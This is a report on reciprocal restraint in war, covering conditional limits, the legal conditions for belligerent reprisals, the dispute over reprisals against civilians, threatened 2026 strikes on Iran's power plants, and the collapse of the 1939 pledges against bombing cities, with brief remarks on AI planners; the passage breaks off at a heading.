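# Reciprocal restraint in war: reprisals, escalation and AI planners

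## What a conditional limit is

Reciprocal restraint in war means holding back from some weapon, target or place for as long as the enemy holds back too. Warring parties have practised it with poison gas, prisoners and, for a time, the bombing of cities. It rests on conditional limits, which are restrictions that one side places on its own conduct and keeps only while its enemy keeps the same restriction or a matching one. The two sides' restrictions can differ. In *Arms and Influence*, excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), the American economist Thomas Schelling gave the Korean War as an example. The United States did not bomb across the Yalu river into China or use nuclear weapons. The other side did not bomb South Korea or the American bases in Japan, and it left American ships alone apart from fire by shore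 batteries.

Some of these limits overlap with international humanitarian law, the rules that seek to limit the effects of armed conflict by protecting people who are not fighting and restricting weapons and methods. It is also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict (International Committee of the Red Cross, *What is international humanitarian law?*, 2022). The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* summarises the legal definition of a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian objects. Article 52 of Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks and reprisals against civilian objects (*Additional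 Protocols (1977) to the Geneva Conventions (1949) (Extracts)*, 2022). A rail bridge that carries troop trains is a military objective even in the middle of a city, and the flats beside it are civilian objects.

This report also uses two terms that don't come from law. Escalation occurs when one side in a conflict abandons a restraint or crosses a threshold it had respected. An AI planner is an AI system that proposes or selects military actions to achieve stated aims within stated limits.

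The clearest conditional limit in treaty form is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, concludes from this phrase that if one belligerent uses gas, its opponent may use gas in return, and that the ban does not protect an enemy outside the treaty, such as a colony or an insurgent group. Many governments stated this explicitly in reservations when they joined. According to NTI, the reservations and the contractual wording together turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement.

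An unconditional limit binds a belligerent whatever its adversary does. The later conventions banning biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) set limits of this kind. Each state separately commits "never under any circumstances" to use them, and Zanders notes that most parties have since withdrawn their reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol to avoid a contradiction. The rest of humanitarian law has moved the same way. Ordinary treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty that another party has materially breached, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Changing the Paradigm to Rein in Retaliation in Armed Conflict*, the duty to respect humanitarian law "does not depend on reciprocity".

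Even when a rule is unconditional, a belligerent may obey it only as long as its enemy does. *Arms and Influence* makes this argument about the Geneva Conventions in the Second World War. Moral obligation was "notably absent" among many of the governments that kept them, and a charge of breaking them would have been a minor embarrassment, so Schelling concluded that most countries complied for the sake of reciprocity. He reached this conclusion by elimination rather than from government records, and habit or military discipline could account for some of the same behaviour.

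### The six components

The promise "We will not do it if you do not" leaves most of the practical questions open. A usable conditional limit has six components, and the table compares them with two real texts. One is the 1925 gas ban as the reservations modified it. The other is a statement that the United Kingdom made, when it ratified Protocol I, about the articles that protect civilians, civilian objects, cultural property, the things a population needs to survive and the natural environment. *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* (1998) reproduces the statement.

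| Component | Question it answers | Gas ban with reservations | British statement of 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | What will we not do? | Use gas or bacteriological weapons | Attack the people and things that Articles 51 to 55 protect |
| The event that counts as breaking it | What must the enemy do to release us? | The enemy's forces, or its allies' forces, fail to comply | "Serious and deliberate attacks" on those people and things |
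| The standard of proof | How sure must we be that it happened? | None given | None given |
| The permitted response | What may we then do? | Treat the ban as no longer binding towards that state | Take measures the same articles forbid, if needed to make the enemy stop, after a formal warning has failed and the highest level of government has decided |
| The cap | How far may the response go? | None on the amount of gas | Not disproportionate to the violations, and nothing that the 1949 Geneva Conventions prohibit |
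| The way back | When does the limit bind us again? | None given | When the violations have ceased |

The British text is far more careful than the gas reservations, largely because it requires the enemy's attacks to be "serious and deliberate". An enemy crew that bombs the wrong town in bad weather does not release Britain from its obligations. As worded, the gas reservations would release a state after a single gas shell fired by its enemy's ally, and they make no exception for mistakes.

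It is hard to prove that an attack was deliberate, because that depends on what somebody intended, usually somebody on the enemy's side, and the statement does not specify how certain Britain must be before it acts. The closest thing to a standard is another paragraph of the same Order, under which commanders decide on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". That paragraph covers military decisions in general, and it identifies the evidence a commander should weigh but not how strong the evidence must be. Returning to the limit raises the same problem, since somebody has to judge that the violations have ceased, and Britain is the only judge in the text.

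Most limits in war are unwritten. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that limits require agreement "or at least some kind of mutual recognition", and that enemies have trouble agreeing on anything. Talking is difficult in wartime because one side may prefer to leave the enemy afraid of what comes next, or may fear that an offer to negotiate will look like eagerness. Enemies are left with tacit bargaining, Schelling's term for bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible. Each side shows what it proposes through its conduct and watches what the other does.

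Bargaining of this kind favours simple rules. *Arms and Influence* gives the example of gas, where "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom. Two enemies guessing separately would be unlikely to reach the same answers to those questions. National borders and rivers also work as limits because they are on everybody's map. But tacit bargaining leaves "little room for fine print", and five of the six components are fine print. Two belligerents can therefore share a limit for months with quite different ideas of what would break it and what a fair answer would be, and find this out only at the first incident. An AI planner told only to spare cities while the enemy spares them would be in a similar position. It would have the limit and a rough idea of the event that breaks it, but would have to supply the rest itself.

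### What it is easily confused with

*Restraint for one's own reasons.* A belligerent may leave a target alone because attacking it would not be worth it, because opinion at home or abroad would turn, or because the weapons have better uses. These reasons do not depend on how the enemy behaves. The distinction from a conditional limit is less clear when the motive is reputation. Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) of "strategic reciprocity", in which states hold back because restraint brings legitimacy, allies or a stronger claim to good treatment later. His example is the American debate after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some argued for dropping the Geneva protections because terrorist groups did not reciprocate, while Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war, wanted to keep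 them regardless. McCain's position involved reciprocity, since he hoped that someone would eventually return the restraint, but it was not a conditional limit, because no act of the enemy would have ended it.

A *deterrent threat* is a promise to do harm if the adversary does some stated thing. Every conditional limit contains such a threat and adds an assurance that we will refrain as long as the adversary does. A government can make the threat without the assurance, for example by threatening to answer a gas attack with an invasion while offering no restraint of its own. The British statement shows how easily the two can be mixed. On its face, it accepts obligations on the basis that the adversary will observe them too. But according to Hansard (1998), the official record of debates, the government told Parliament in January 1998 that its planned statements "reserve our right to threaten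 reprisals" if an enemy attacked British civilians. An adversary who hears only the threat has less reason to hold back than one who also believes the assurance.

*Retorsion* is an unfriendly but lawful act done in response to an unfriendly or unlawful one. In a routine Cold War example from *Arms and Influence*, the Soviet Union excludes a cultural visit and the United States cancels one in return. The cancellation breaks no law of war. A belligerent reprisal, by contrast, is an act that would otherwise break the law of war, done in response to an enemy's breach to make the enemy comply again. The law tolerates it only exceptionally and under strict conditions.

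Revenge can look exactly like a reprisal from the air or from the ground, but the two differ in purpose. The ICRC's casebook entry on reprisals defines a reprisal as aimed at "terminating the enemy's violation". In practice, the difference shows later, in when the bombing stops. If it stops once the enemy ends the violation, it was probably a reprisal. If it goes on until somebody feels that the harm has been repaid, it was revenge, and the enemy could never have ended it by complying.

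### Positive and negative reciprocity

The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die*, also by Peeler, describes reciprocity as the idea that restraint should be met with restraint and violation with reprisal. These are separate policies, and a belligerent can adopt one without the other. Positive reciprocity means "I comply so that you will". Examples include a commander feeding his prisoners well because the enemy holds prisoners too, and Russia and Ukraine exchanging captives. Negative reciprocity means "I violate because you did". It includes both calculated reprisals and a soldier shooting a prisoner after losing a friend.

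A conditional limit combines positive and negative reciprocity. While it holds, the parties see only the positive kind. After a breach the negative kind takes over, and whether the positive kind returns depends largely on the cap on retaliation and the way back to restraint. Modern humanitarian law tries to keep positive reciprocity and forbid most of the negative kind, but whether that is possible is disputed. In Schelling's account, only the threat of reciprocity, retaliation or the breakdown of all restraint enforces a tacit understanding, which suggests that positive reciprocity would fade if nobody feared the negative kind. Peeler thinks that reputation, shared legal culture and recognition of the enemy as a moral subject can sustain restraint when direct exchange fails. His argument is more convincing for states that care about an audience than for a belligerent that has stopped caring,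 which is the case Schelling had in mind.

### Restraint mistaken for a bargain

Suppose side A is using all its bombers against side B's army. It does not bomb B's cities, but only because it has no aircraft to spare. B also has bombers and wants its cities to stay intact. After a few weeks without raids on its cities, B concludes that the two sides have an understanding, and it leaves A's cities alone in return.

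Nothing B sees can correct the mistake. Suppose B began with three explanations in mind: a 40% chance that A was offering a bargain, a 40% chance that A was busy elsewhere, and a 20% chance that A had bombers free and would raid cities on the first clear night. Quiet weeks rule out the last explanation. They are equally likely under the other two, so each rises to 50% and stays there, however long the quiet lasts. B is right to feel safer, but it still can't tell which of the two explanations is true, and how long it will stay safe depends on which one is.

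The two explanations can be told apart only by an event that they predict differently, such as a breach by B. If a B crew hits one of A's cities, an A that believed in a bargain should protest or hit back, and an A that was merely busy should carry on as before. This is a poor test because a busy A might retaliate out of anger, a bargaining A might lack the aircraft to answer, and B has to risk the limit it wants to keep. B could ask A whether there is a bargain, but A has an obvious reason to say yes, since its own cities are protected and it gives up nothing in return. Public pledges, such as those Franklin Roosevelt asked for in his 1939 appeal against the bombing of civilians, have the same problem.

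The other test arises without anyone planning it. A's land campaign ends, which frees its bombers, and A sends them against the rail yards in B's largest city. The yards are military objectives, but some of the bombs fall on the streets around them. A never made a promise, so its staff see only a new phase of the war, while B sees a betrayal. *Arms and Influence* distinguishes two motives for escalating a conflict, which fit these two readings. One is tactical need, as when China entered the Korean War to stop the Americans from conquering the whole peninsula, rather than to answer a particular incident. The other is the wish to punish a breach or warn against another. A acts from the first motive, and B acts from the second if it now bombs A's cities. Because A knows of no breach, it takes B's raid for an unprovoked attack on civilians. A then has a grievance of its own, and each side believes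 the other committed the first violation.

B's retaliation cannot bring A back to a rule that A never thought it was keeping. It might persuade A to adopt one, if A understands that B had been sparing A's cities on a condition and would do so again. Bombs alone are unlikely to convey that. Apart from any question of fairness, the formal warning in the British statement would be useful here because A would learn, before either side lost a city, that B had believed they had a bargain.

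The mistake can also end well. If A realises in time that B's restraint depends on A's own, A has a reason to keep sparing cities after its bombers are free, and the bargain that B imagined becomes real. Schelling thought that nearly all such thresholds are matters of belief and expectation. His chief example was nuclear weapons, whose non-use in Korea became a precedent over the years.

The restraints on bombing in Europe after 1939 lasted "for an unexpectedly long time", according to Quester's *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe* (1963). Their duration alone cannot show whether the two sides had a bargain or had other uses for their bombers.

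## When a reprisal is lawful

The British statement of 1998 summarizes the conditions for belligerent reprisals that states and courts worked out over more than a century. An act that meets all of them is lawful even though the law of war otherwise forbids it, while one that fails any of them is an ordinary violation and often a war crime. In *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, Moir lists seven such conditions in customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Two of the seven, giving notice and trying every other remedy first, belong together in practice, and combining them leaves six.

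### The six conditions

A reprisal is lawful only if the enemy has already broken the law of war and the side planning the reprisal has established this by investigating. The Lieber Code, instructions issued to the Union army in 1863 during the American Civil War, allowed retaliation only after "careful inquiry into the real occurrence". If there was no breach, the supposed reprisal is itself the first breach. Starting the war illegally does not count as a breach for this purpose because, as Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the 2026 Iran war explains, the law of war binds the aggressor and the victim equally.

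Civilian deaths are the usual hard case. A wrecked street may result from a deliberate attack on civilians, an honest mistake or a strike on a military objective important enough to justify the harm. An investigator who sees the damage but not the enemy's orders may be unable to tell which.

The best-known ruling on reprisals is the award that three Swiss arbitrators gave in 1928 on fighting between German and Portuguese forces in Africa, printed in *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929). In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral, a German official and two German officers were killed at the Portuguese post of Naulilaa in Angola, near the border with German South West Africa. Quimbee's *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)* attributes the killings to a series of miscommunications, including poor translation. The governor of German South West Africa sent troops to attack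 several Portuguese posts, and they took the fort at Naulilaa in December. After the war, Germany argued that these attacks were lawful reprisals. The arbitrators rejected the argument because Germany had lacked sufficient cause, had made no prior demand and had responded far out of proportion.

The same award deals with a mistake on the German side. In August 1914 a rumour reached German East Africa that Portugal had declared war. The governor asked the Portuguese whether it was true and meanwhile ordered his border posts not to attack, but the order went out by wireless, and the post at Sasabara had no receiver. Its commander, Dr Weck, expected an attack, so he struck the Portuguese post at Maziua first, at dawn. His men killed the head of the post and a woman, and burnt the post. When the governor learned that there was no war, he expressed regret, ordered the return of the captured weapons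 and opened an inquiry into Weck. Germany later accepted liability. Both incidents began with a misunderstanding, but at Maziua the governor checked the facts and apologised, and the damage was limited to one post.

Naulilaa needs some care as a precedent for belligerent reprisals because Germany acted before it declared war on Portugal in March 1916. Darcy (2003), in *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals*, separates belligerent reprisals from armed reprisals in peacetime. Lawyers have nonetheless applied the award's requirements of warning and proportion in the law of war.

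A reprisal must also aim to make the enemy comply, because only the prospect of compliance excuses it. In 1946 a Norwegian court trying Germans for crimes committed during the occupation concluded from this that a reprisal must be public and announced as a reprisal, since an enemy who does not know what an act is for cannot respond by behaving better.

The massacre at the Ardeatine Caves was a reprisal in name only. On 23 March 1944 Italian partisans set off a bomb in Via Rasella in Rome that killed 33 men of a German police regiment. The German command ordered ten Italians killed for every German. The next day SS men under Herbert Kappler, head of the German security police in the city, shot 335 people in the caves, five more than the order called for, and blew up the entrances. The victims were mostly prisoners who had no part in the bombing, and about 75 of them were Jews. The occupiers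 gave no warning and announced the killings only afterwards, so nobody could have saved the victims by complying with a demand.

There was also no enemy government whose conduct the shootings could correct. A Dutch court made the same point in 1949 in the case of Hanns Albin Rauter, the senior SS officer in the occupied Netherlands. It held that a true reprisal responds to a breach by an organ of the enemy state, and that killing inhabitants of occupied territory for acts of resistance is not a reprisal, whatever the occupier calls it. An Italian military court sentenced Kappler to life imprisonment in 1948. The conditions for a lawful reprisal mattered in such trials because no treaty yet banned reprisals against civilians under occupation, and an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted, also in 1948, that an occupier might lawfully execute hostages as a last resort.

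The third condition is that a reprisal must be a last resort, which normally requires that the enemy has already ignored a warning. A warning might end the violations without a second breach of the law. It also gives the enemy a chance to explain, and at Naulilaa a demand for satisfaction could have revealed the translation problem. This condition is hardest to apply when a violation is still in progress, because more people die with each day spent on protests. Under the US Army's field manual, as amended in 1976, other remedies were "normally" to come first, except where the safety of troops required immediate drastic action. The exception is understandable, but almost any commander under fire could claim it.

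The proportionality of a reprisal is measured against the enemy's breach, whereas the proportionality rule for ordinary attacks weighs civilian harm against military advantage. The Naulilaa arbitrators said that a reprisal out of all proportion to its cause was illegal, even if the law did not require a close match. They found an evident disproportion between one incident with three dead and six acts of reprisal.

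Proportionality is harder to judge when the response differs in kind from the breach. During the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, a US Justice Department lawyer advised that seizing Iranian diplomats would "clearly be a proportionate response" to Iran's seizure of American ones, while reducing their immunity from criminal prosecution would be harder to justify. The second measure is milder, but the first is easier to defend because it copies the original wrong, so there are no different kinds of harm to compare. A rule meant to limit retaliation is therefore biased towards responses in kind, even when a milder response of another kind is available.

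The fifth condition takes the decision away from the people closest to the violation. In its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, excerpted in the ICRC's *Charges*, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a decision at the highest political or military level and excluded local commanders. Under the British manual of 2004, a commander who wants a reprisal must ask the Ministry of Defence, and the request needs clearance at Cabinet level. The obligations belong to the state, and a unit that has just lost people is badly placed to judge whether the enemy's government intended the violation. Weck was a local commander who acted on bad information. Senior officials are further from the anger, but they can still get the facts wrong. The governor of German South West Africa was the highest authority in his colony, and he also answered a misunderstanding with a campaign.

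Finally, a reprisal must stop once the enemy complies, because otherwise the enemy has no reason to comply. In July 1863, Abraham Lincoln ordered reprisals against the Confederacy for killing and enslaving captured Black Union soldiers. For every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war, a Confederate prisoner would be executed, and for every one enslaved, a Confederate prisoner would do hard labour until that soldier was released. The labour could therefore end when the Confederacy complied. An execution might deter the next killing, but later compliance could not reverse it.

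As under the British statement, the state carrying out the reprisal also judges whether the enemy has complied. A week without violations may mean a change of policy or a shortage of ammunition, and a single further attack may be the work of a rogue unit.

### Why a reprisal may not be answered with a reprisal

The bar on counter-reprisals follows from the first condition. Suppose side A deliberately bombs a market, and side B, after giving a warning and meeting every other condition, bombs one of A's markets. (Assume no treaty forbids this.) B's raid was lawful, so A has suffered no breach and has no grounds for a reprisal. If A bombs a second market, it commits a new violation. Without this rule, each raid would justify the next, and neither side would ever have to stop.

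The rule depends on both sides agreeing which raid was the breach. A will say that it aimed at an ammunition store behind the market, so B committed the first violation and A's next raid is an ordinary reprisal. B's raid may also have been excessive, which would make it unlawful and give A a real grievance. No court rules on the dispute while the war goes on. Moir quotes a message that the UN Secretary-General sent to Iran and Iraq in June 1984, after an air attack on a town and the "retaliatory and counter-retaliatory attacks" that followed. The Secretary-General called for all the attacks to stop and did not try to sort them into lawful and unlawful.

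### How the permitted targets shrank

The Lieber Code called retaliation "the sternest feature of war" and accepted that armies could not entirely do without it. Prisoners were the obvious targets because their captors already held them and their own side wanted them back, and Lincoln's order relied on both facts.

The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare did not cover reprisals, but under its general participation clause it applied only between its parties, and only if all the belligerents in the war were parties. One small ally that had not ratified could therefore make the whole treaty inapplicable, and a belligerent could lose its treaty protection without either side having broken the rules. Serbia, for one, had not ratified when the First World War began. The clause lost most of its importance in 1946, when the international tribunal at Nuremberg found that by 1939 the Hague rules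 had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed.

Treaties then removed one group of targets after another:

| Year | Treaty | What it put beyond reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Geneva Convention on prisoners of war | Prisoners of war |
| 1949 | The four Geneva Conventions | The wounded, sick and shipwrecked; medical and religious personnel; medical buildings and equipment; civilians in occupied territory and their property |
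| 1954 | Hague Convention on cultural property | Cultural property |
| 1977 | Protocol I, Articles 51 to 56 | All civilians; civilian objects; historic monuments and places of worship; food, crops and water supplies; the natural environment; dams, dykes and nuclear power stations |

In October 1942 Germany put 1,370 British prisoners in chains, despite the ban of 1929. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the Germans were treating prisoners as hostages for events on the battlefield in which the prisoners could have had no part. By then Britain had chained German prisoners in reply, which the same convention forbade.

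Before 1977, according to Moir, a belligerent could still direct a reprisal at enemy forces, at other military objectives and at enemy civilians in their own country. Protocol I banned reprisals against those civilians. That leaves little for a reprisal to permit, because attacking enemy soldiers is already lawful. A state bound by the Protocol can still take a reprisal by fighting enemy forces in an otherwise unlawful manner or with an otherwise unlawful weapon, provided that no treaty bans the weapon "under any circumstances". A treaty now bans chemical weapons in those terms.

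A state bound by Protocol I's ban on reprisals cannot suspend it on the ground that an enemy attack on its civilians was a material breach of the treaty. Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for humanitarian treaties and specifically mentions bans on reprisals. Under Article 51(8) of Protocol I, too, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Neither article creates a ban for a state that never accepted one.

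### What remains open, and for which states

Protocol I has 174 parties. Moir compared what states with doubts said about reprisals when they joined, or decided not to, with what they have said since.

| State | Position on the Protocol | Later statements and practice |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Reserved a right to take measures that Articles 51 to 55 forbid, under conditions | Told the UN's International Law Commission in 2022 that belligerent reprisals remain part of customary law |
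| France | Declared that Article 51(8) must not hinder means "indispensable" for protecting its civilians against grave and deliberate violations | Its manuals of 2001, 2012 and 2022 forbid reprisals against civilians; in 2022 it denied that the related ban for the environment was custom, but accepted that it might become so |
| Germany | Will answer serious and systematic violations with all means that international law admits | Its manuals forbid reprisals against civilians; in 2022 it welcomed recognition of the ban for the environment |
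| Italy | Nearly the same words as Germany | Its manual of 1991 repeats the declaration and also lists protected civilians among forbidden targets |
| Egypt | Similar words, "on the basis of reciprocity" | Told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that the bans are absolute and customary |
| United States | Not a party | Its Law of War Manual treats reprisals as generally permissible under customary law |
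| Israel | Not a party | Said in 2022 that the Protocol's articles on reprisals are not custom, while apparently approving of the environmental ban as a development of the law |

Germany, Italy and Egypt promised to use every means that the law admits, but this wording leaves open whether the law admits reprisals against civilians. Moir therefore counts the British text as the only unequivocal reservation.

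The American position goes back to the 1980s. In 1987 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, objected that if an enemy deliberately attacked American civilians, Article 51 would forbid the United States "to reply in kind". He accepted that the government might choose not to reply that way for political or humanitarian reasons, but thought that giving up the option removed a deterrent that protected civilians on all sides. The Law of War Manual repeats this argument, but also gives practical reasons for not using the right: reprisals divert scarce forces, may strengthen the enemy's will and frequently lead to escalation.

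The United States has accepted the ban for some weapons. It is a party to the amended mines protocol of 1996, which forbids aiming mines and booby-traps at civilians even as a reprisal. For most other weapons, no treaty forbids states outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan, from reprisals against the civilian population of the enemy's own territory. Whether such a reprisal is lawful then depends on customary law. Custom matters for Britain too, because a reservation changes a state's obligations under the treaty but not under a customary rule with the same content.

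### The dispute over reprisals against civilians

The boldest claim for a customary ban on reprisals against civilians comes from *Kupreškić*. On 16 April 1993 Bosnian Croat forces attacked the village of Ahmići and killed Muslim civilians in their homes. The defence suggested that Muslims had been doing the same to Croats. The judges rejected this argument outright, calling reciprocity irrelevant to obligations such as the duty not to attack civilians. They then considered whether reprisals against civilians in a combat zone were unlawful even for states outside Protocol I.

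In the passages that the ICRC reproduces, they admitted that they could not find a consistent body of state practice. They relied instead on the Martens Clause, an old provision of the Hague conventions that protects people under "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no written rule covers them. They held that pressure from those principles can turn what states believe to be law into a customary rule, even if practice is scant. As evidence of that belief, they cited a 1970 UN General Assembly resolution, the number of states that had ratified the Protocol and the fact that only Iraq, in the 1980s, seemed to have claimed the right in an actual war.

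They also pointed to Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum rules for civil wars and forbids violence against people taking no part in the fighting. They said it would be absurd for the law to forbid reprisals against civilians in a civil war but allow them in a war between states.

The presiding judge was Antonio Cassese (ICTY, *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic*, 2000). Moir notes that in 1984 Cassese had described the Protocol's ban as a departure from existing law that bound only the Protocol's parties. That view is compatible with the tribunal's if the ban became customary law between 1984 and the judgment, but by the tribunal's own account there was little practice to show this happening.

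The British manual called the reasoning behind the finding on custom "unconvincing" and contrary to most existing state practice. The British international lawyer Christopher Greenwood pointed out that Bosnia and Croatia were both parties to the Protocol without reservations, and that the 1949 Conventions protected the victims because they were already in the hands of enemy forces. The finding on custom therefore did not affect the outcome of the case. Greenwood made a stronger objection to the argument from ratifications, which is that a state can accept a new treaty obligation without saying that it already bound every state.

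The Red Cross study of customary law is more cautious. Its Rule 146, as given in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, forbids reprisals against persons protected by the Geneva Conventions, a group that excludes civilians under bombardment in their own country. The study found it "difficult to conclude" that a specific ban on reprisals against those civilians had formed, because of some contrary practice. It found it equally difficult to say that a right to such reprisals still existed based on the ambiguous practice of a few states. The ICRC's casebook lists the civilian population among the targets that are "always prohibited", but it cites only treaty articles for this.

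Moir thinks the study is too cautious. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, 77 of 94 states voted for Article 51, only France voted against it, and all but two of the sixteen that abstained have since joined the Protocol. When the General Assembly declared in 2007 that civilians must not be the object of attack, "including by way of reprisal", the United States cast the only vote against. During the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, the Security Council demanded that both sides stop attacking civilian targets, although neither was then bound by the Protocol. Greenwood answers that such appeals can go beyond what existing law requires. Moir finds that the ban is more likely than not to be customary law, but that Britain and the United States are not bound by it because they objected persistently while it formed.

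This case rests mostly on what states have said. This is defensible for a prohibition, because a state may have many reasons other than law for never bombing civilians in reprisal. It also means the rule has had few tests, and several of the states outside the Protocol are among those most often at war.

Other critics accept that the ban may exist but object that it leaves no means of enforcement. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff said in 1986 that the Protocol removed an important sanction against violations. Greenwood called a ban on answering attacks on one's own civilians a "moral stance which public opinion will not sustain". The Yugoslavia tribunal replied that reprisals fall on people who did not commit the violation and may not support those who did. It added that war crimes trials were "beginning to prove fairly efficacious" as a substitute.

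Moir concedes that recent wars give no compelling evidence for the tribunal's optimism. The tribunal's own judgment came almost seven years after the attack on Ahmići. Courts punish the people responsible, but too late to stop the campaign they took part in. Reprisals can come within days, but they harm people who aren't responsible for the violations. The critics' case also depends on whether reprisals, or the threat of them, stop violations, which is a question of evidence rather than law.

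### Iran's power plants, March 2026

The argument became practical in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran struck merchant ships and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about 27% of the world's seaborne trade in crude oil and petroleum products. In late March Donald Trump warned that American forces would strike Iran's power plants unless the strait reopened. He then postponed any strikes for five days, citing "productive conversations" with Tehran. Iran's foreign ministry denied that any such conversations were taking place.

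Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and lawyer who teaches at Duke University, defended the threatened strikes in Lawfire's *Two distinct reasons striking Iran's power plants is lawful*. His main argument, which does not rely on reprisal, is that the plants are military objectives because Iran's armed forces draw on the same grid as civilians, as American bases do at home. The grid also powers the Revolutionary Guard's businesses, and the United States, unlike many other states, counts industries that sustain a war as military objectives. He accepts that civilian harm must not be excessive, but follows the Law of War Manual in counting only immediate or direct harm, such as deaths in a hospital soon after its power fails.

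Just Security's Q&A, which does not mention Dunlap, starts from the opposite presumption, that power plants are civilian unless a particular one meets the definition of a military objective. Two of its authors reject the theory of war-sustaining objects. They also count indirect but foreseeable harm, including failures of water, food supply and healthcare as the damage spreads through the grid. Much of the disagreement is about which harms to count. Both sides would count a patient who dies the night the ventilators stop, but Dunlap might not count one who dies from bad water three weeks later.

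Dunlap also argues that the strikes would be lawful reprisals even against plants that are civilian objects. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to Protocol I, and the United States denies that the ban on such reprisals is customary law. To show that the conditions for a lawful reprisal are met, Dunlap cites attacks on as many as sixteen civilian vessels and an American admiral's count of more than 300 deliberate attacks on civilian targets. Trump had given an explicit warning. Diplomacy showed no sign of succeeding, and Dunlap saw no other reasonable way to secure compliance.

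A Just Security article found it "difficult to conclude" from public conduct that anyone in the war had met the conditions. The article adds that at least some of the Protocol's bans may now be customary law, though this is contested.

Dunlap's argument is strong on the prior breach, since attacks on neutral merchant ships broke the law and were still going on. It is weaker on the purpose of the strikes. A reprisal may demand only that the enemy stop breaking the law of war, but according to Lawfire, Trump's warning demanded an open strait. The two demands overlap while Iran keeps the strait closed by attacking ships. If Iran stopped the attacks and insurers still kept tankers away, a reprisal would no longer be lawful, even though Trump's demand had not been met. Dunlap also suggests that the strikes might end the war and give Iranians a better chance to overthrow their government, but neither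 purpose can justify a reprisal. It is also doubtful that strikes were a last resort, at least while the president himself was describing productive talks.

Even if the strikes met the conditions, their lawfulness could depend on which country's aircraft carried them out. Moir treats only Britain and the United States as persistent objectors. On that view, an American reprisal against a civilian power plant might be lawful and an Israeli reprisal against the same plant in the same campaign unlawful.

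## How the limit on bombing cities broke down in 1940

No treaty in force in 1939 dealt with air bombardment in any detail. A commission of jurists had drafted rules at The Hague in 1923, but governments never ratified them. The limit on bombing cities therefore depended mainly on promises the belligerents made in the first days of the war, and by the end of 1940 neither Britain nor Germany was keeping them.

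### The promises of September 1939

On 1 September 1939, as German forces invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the British, French, Italian, German and Polish governments each to declare that its forces would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities from the air (Roosevelt, 1939). Despite this absolute wording, the pledge was conditional on all of a government's opponents scrupulously observing the same rules. Read strictly, that condition meant a breach by any one opponent would release a government from its promise to all of them.

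France answered the same evening, in a note that the American ambassador in Paris, Bullitt (1939), cabled to Washington. French commanders already had orders to bomb only "strictly military objectives", but France reserved the right to any action it "might consider appropriate" if the adversary did not observe the same restrictions. Britain and France then declared jointly that their commanders had similar orders (Hansard, 1939). The declaration's reservation, printed in the Gisborne Herald's *Warfare Rules* (1939), has almost the same wording as the French one. The British orders allowed attacks on the armed forces' depots and fuel stores but not on factories, and crews had to be able to identify the target.

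The Allied promises stated the limit and loosely described what would break it, but they lacked the other four of the six components of a usable conditional limit. They let the Allies respond however they thought appropriate, and set no standard of proof for a violation, no cap on the response and no way to restore the limit afterwards.

Hitler's reply had the same structure. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, read it to the House of Lords in mid-September (Hansard, *War and Civilians German Declarations*, 1939). Hitler endorsed Roosevelt's request "unconditionally" and wrote that the German air force had orders to attack only military objectives, but he called it a "self-evident prerequisite" that the opposing air forces keep the same rule. He was blunter in the Reichstag on 1 September, where he promised an enemy who fought by other methods an answer that would "deprive him of hearing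 and sight".

Lord Strabolgi, a Labour peer, asked Halifax whether Hitler's promise covered Poland or only the war with Britain. Halifax had no information beyond the text, but he saw no geographical limit in it.

The German air force was already bombing Polish cities. In 1943 a British minister told Parliament that German aircraft had bombed Warsaw six times on 1 September 1939 alone (Hansard, 1943). In the middle of that month Hitler's headquarters announced that German forces would now bombard open towns in Poland. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) took this as his real answer to Roosevelt. Roosevelt then received a Polish telegram that reported thousands of civilians dead or wounded in towns and villages without any considerable military objective. He replied on 18 September that he was "deeply shocked" (*Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, 1939). Warsaw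 surrendered on 27 September.

Historians disagree about how to classify the bombing of Warsaw. The city was by then under siege and defended by its garrison, so many histories treat the air attacks as support for the German army. That does not explain the villages in the Polish telegram or the announcement about open towns. Whatever Hitler intended in Warsaw, the condition in Roosevelt's appeal had been broken within three weeks, at least in the view of Poland's allies.

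### The first winter

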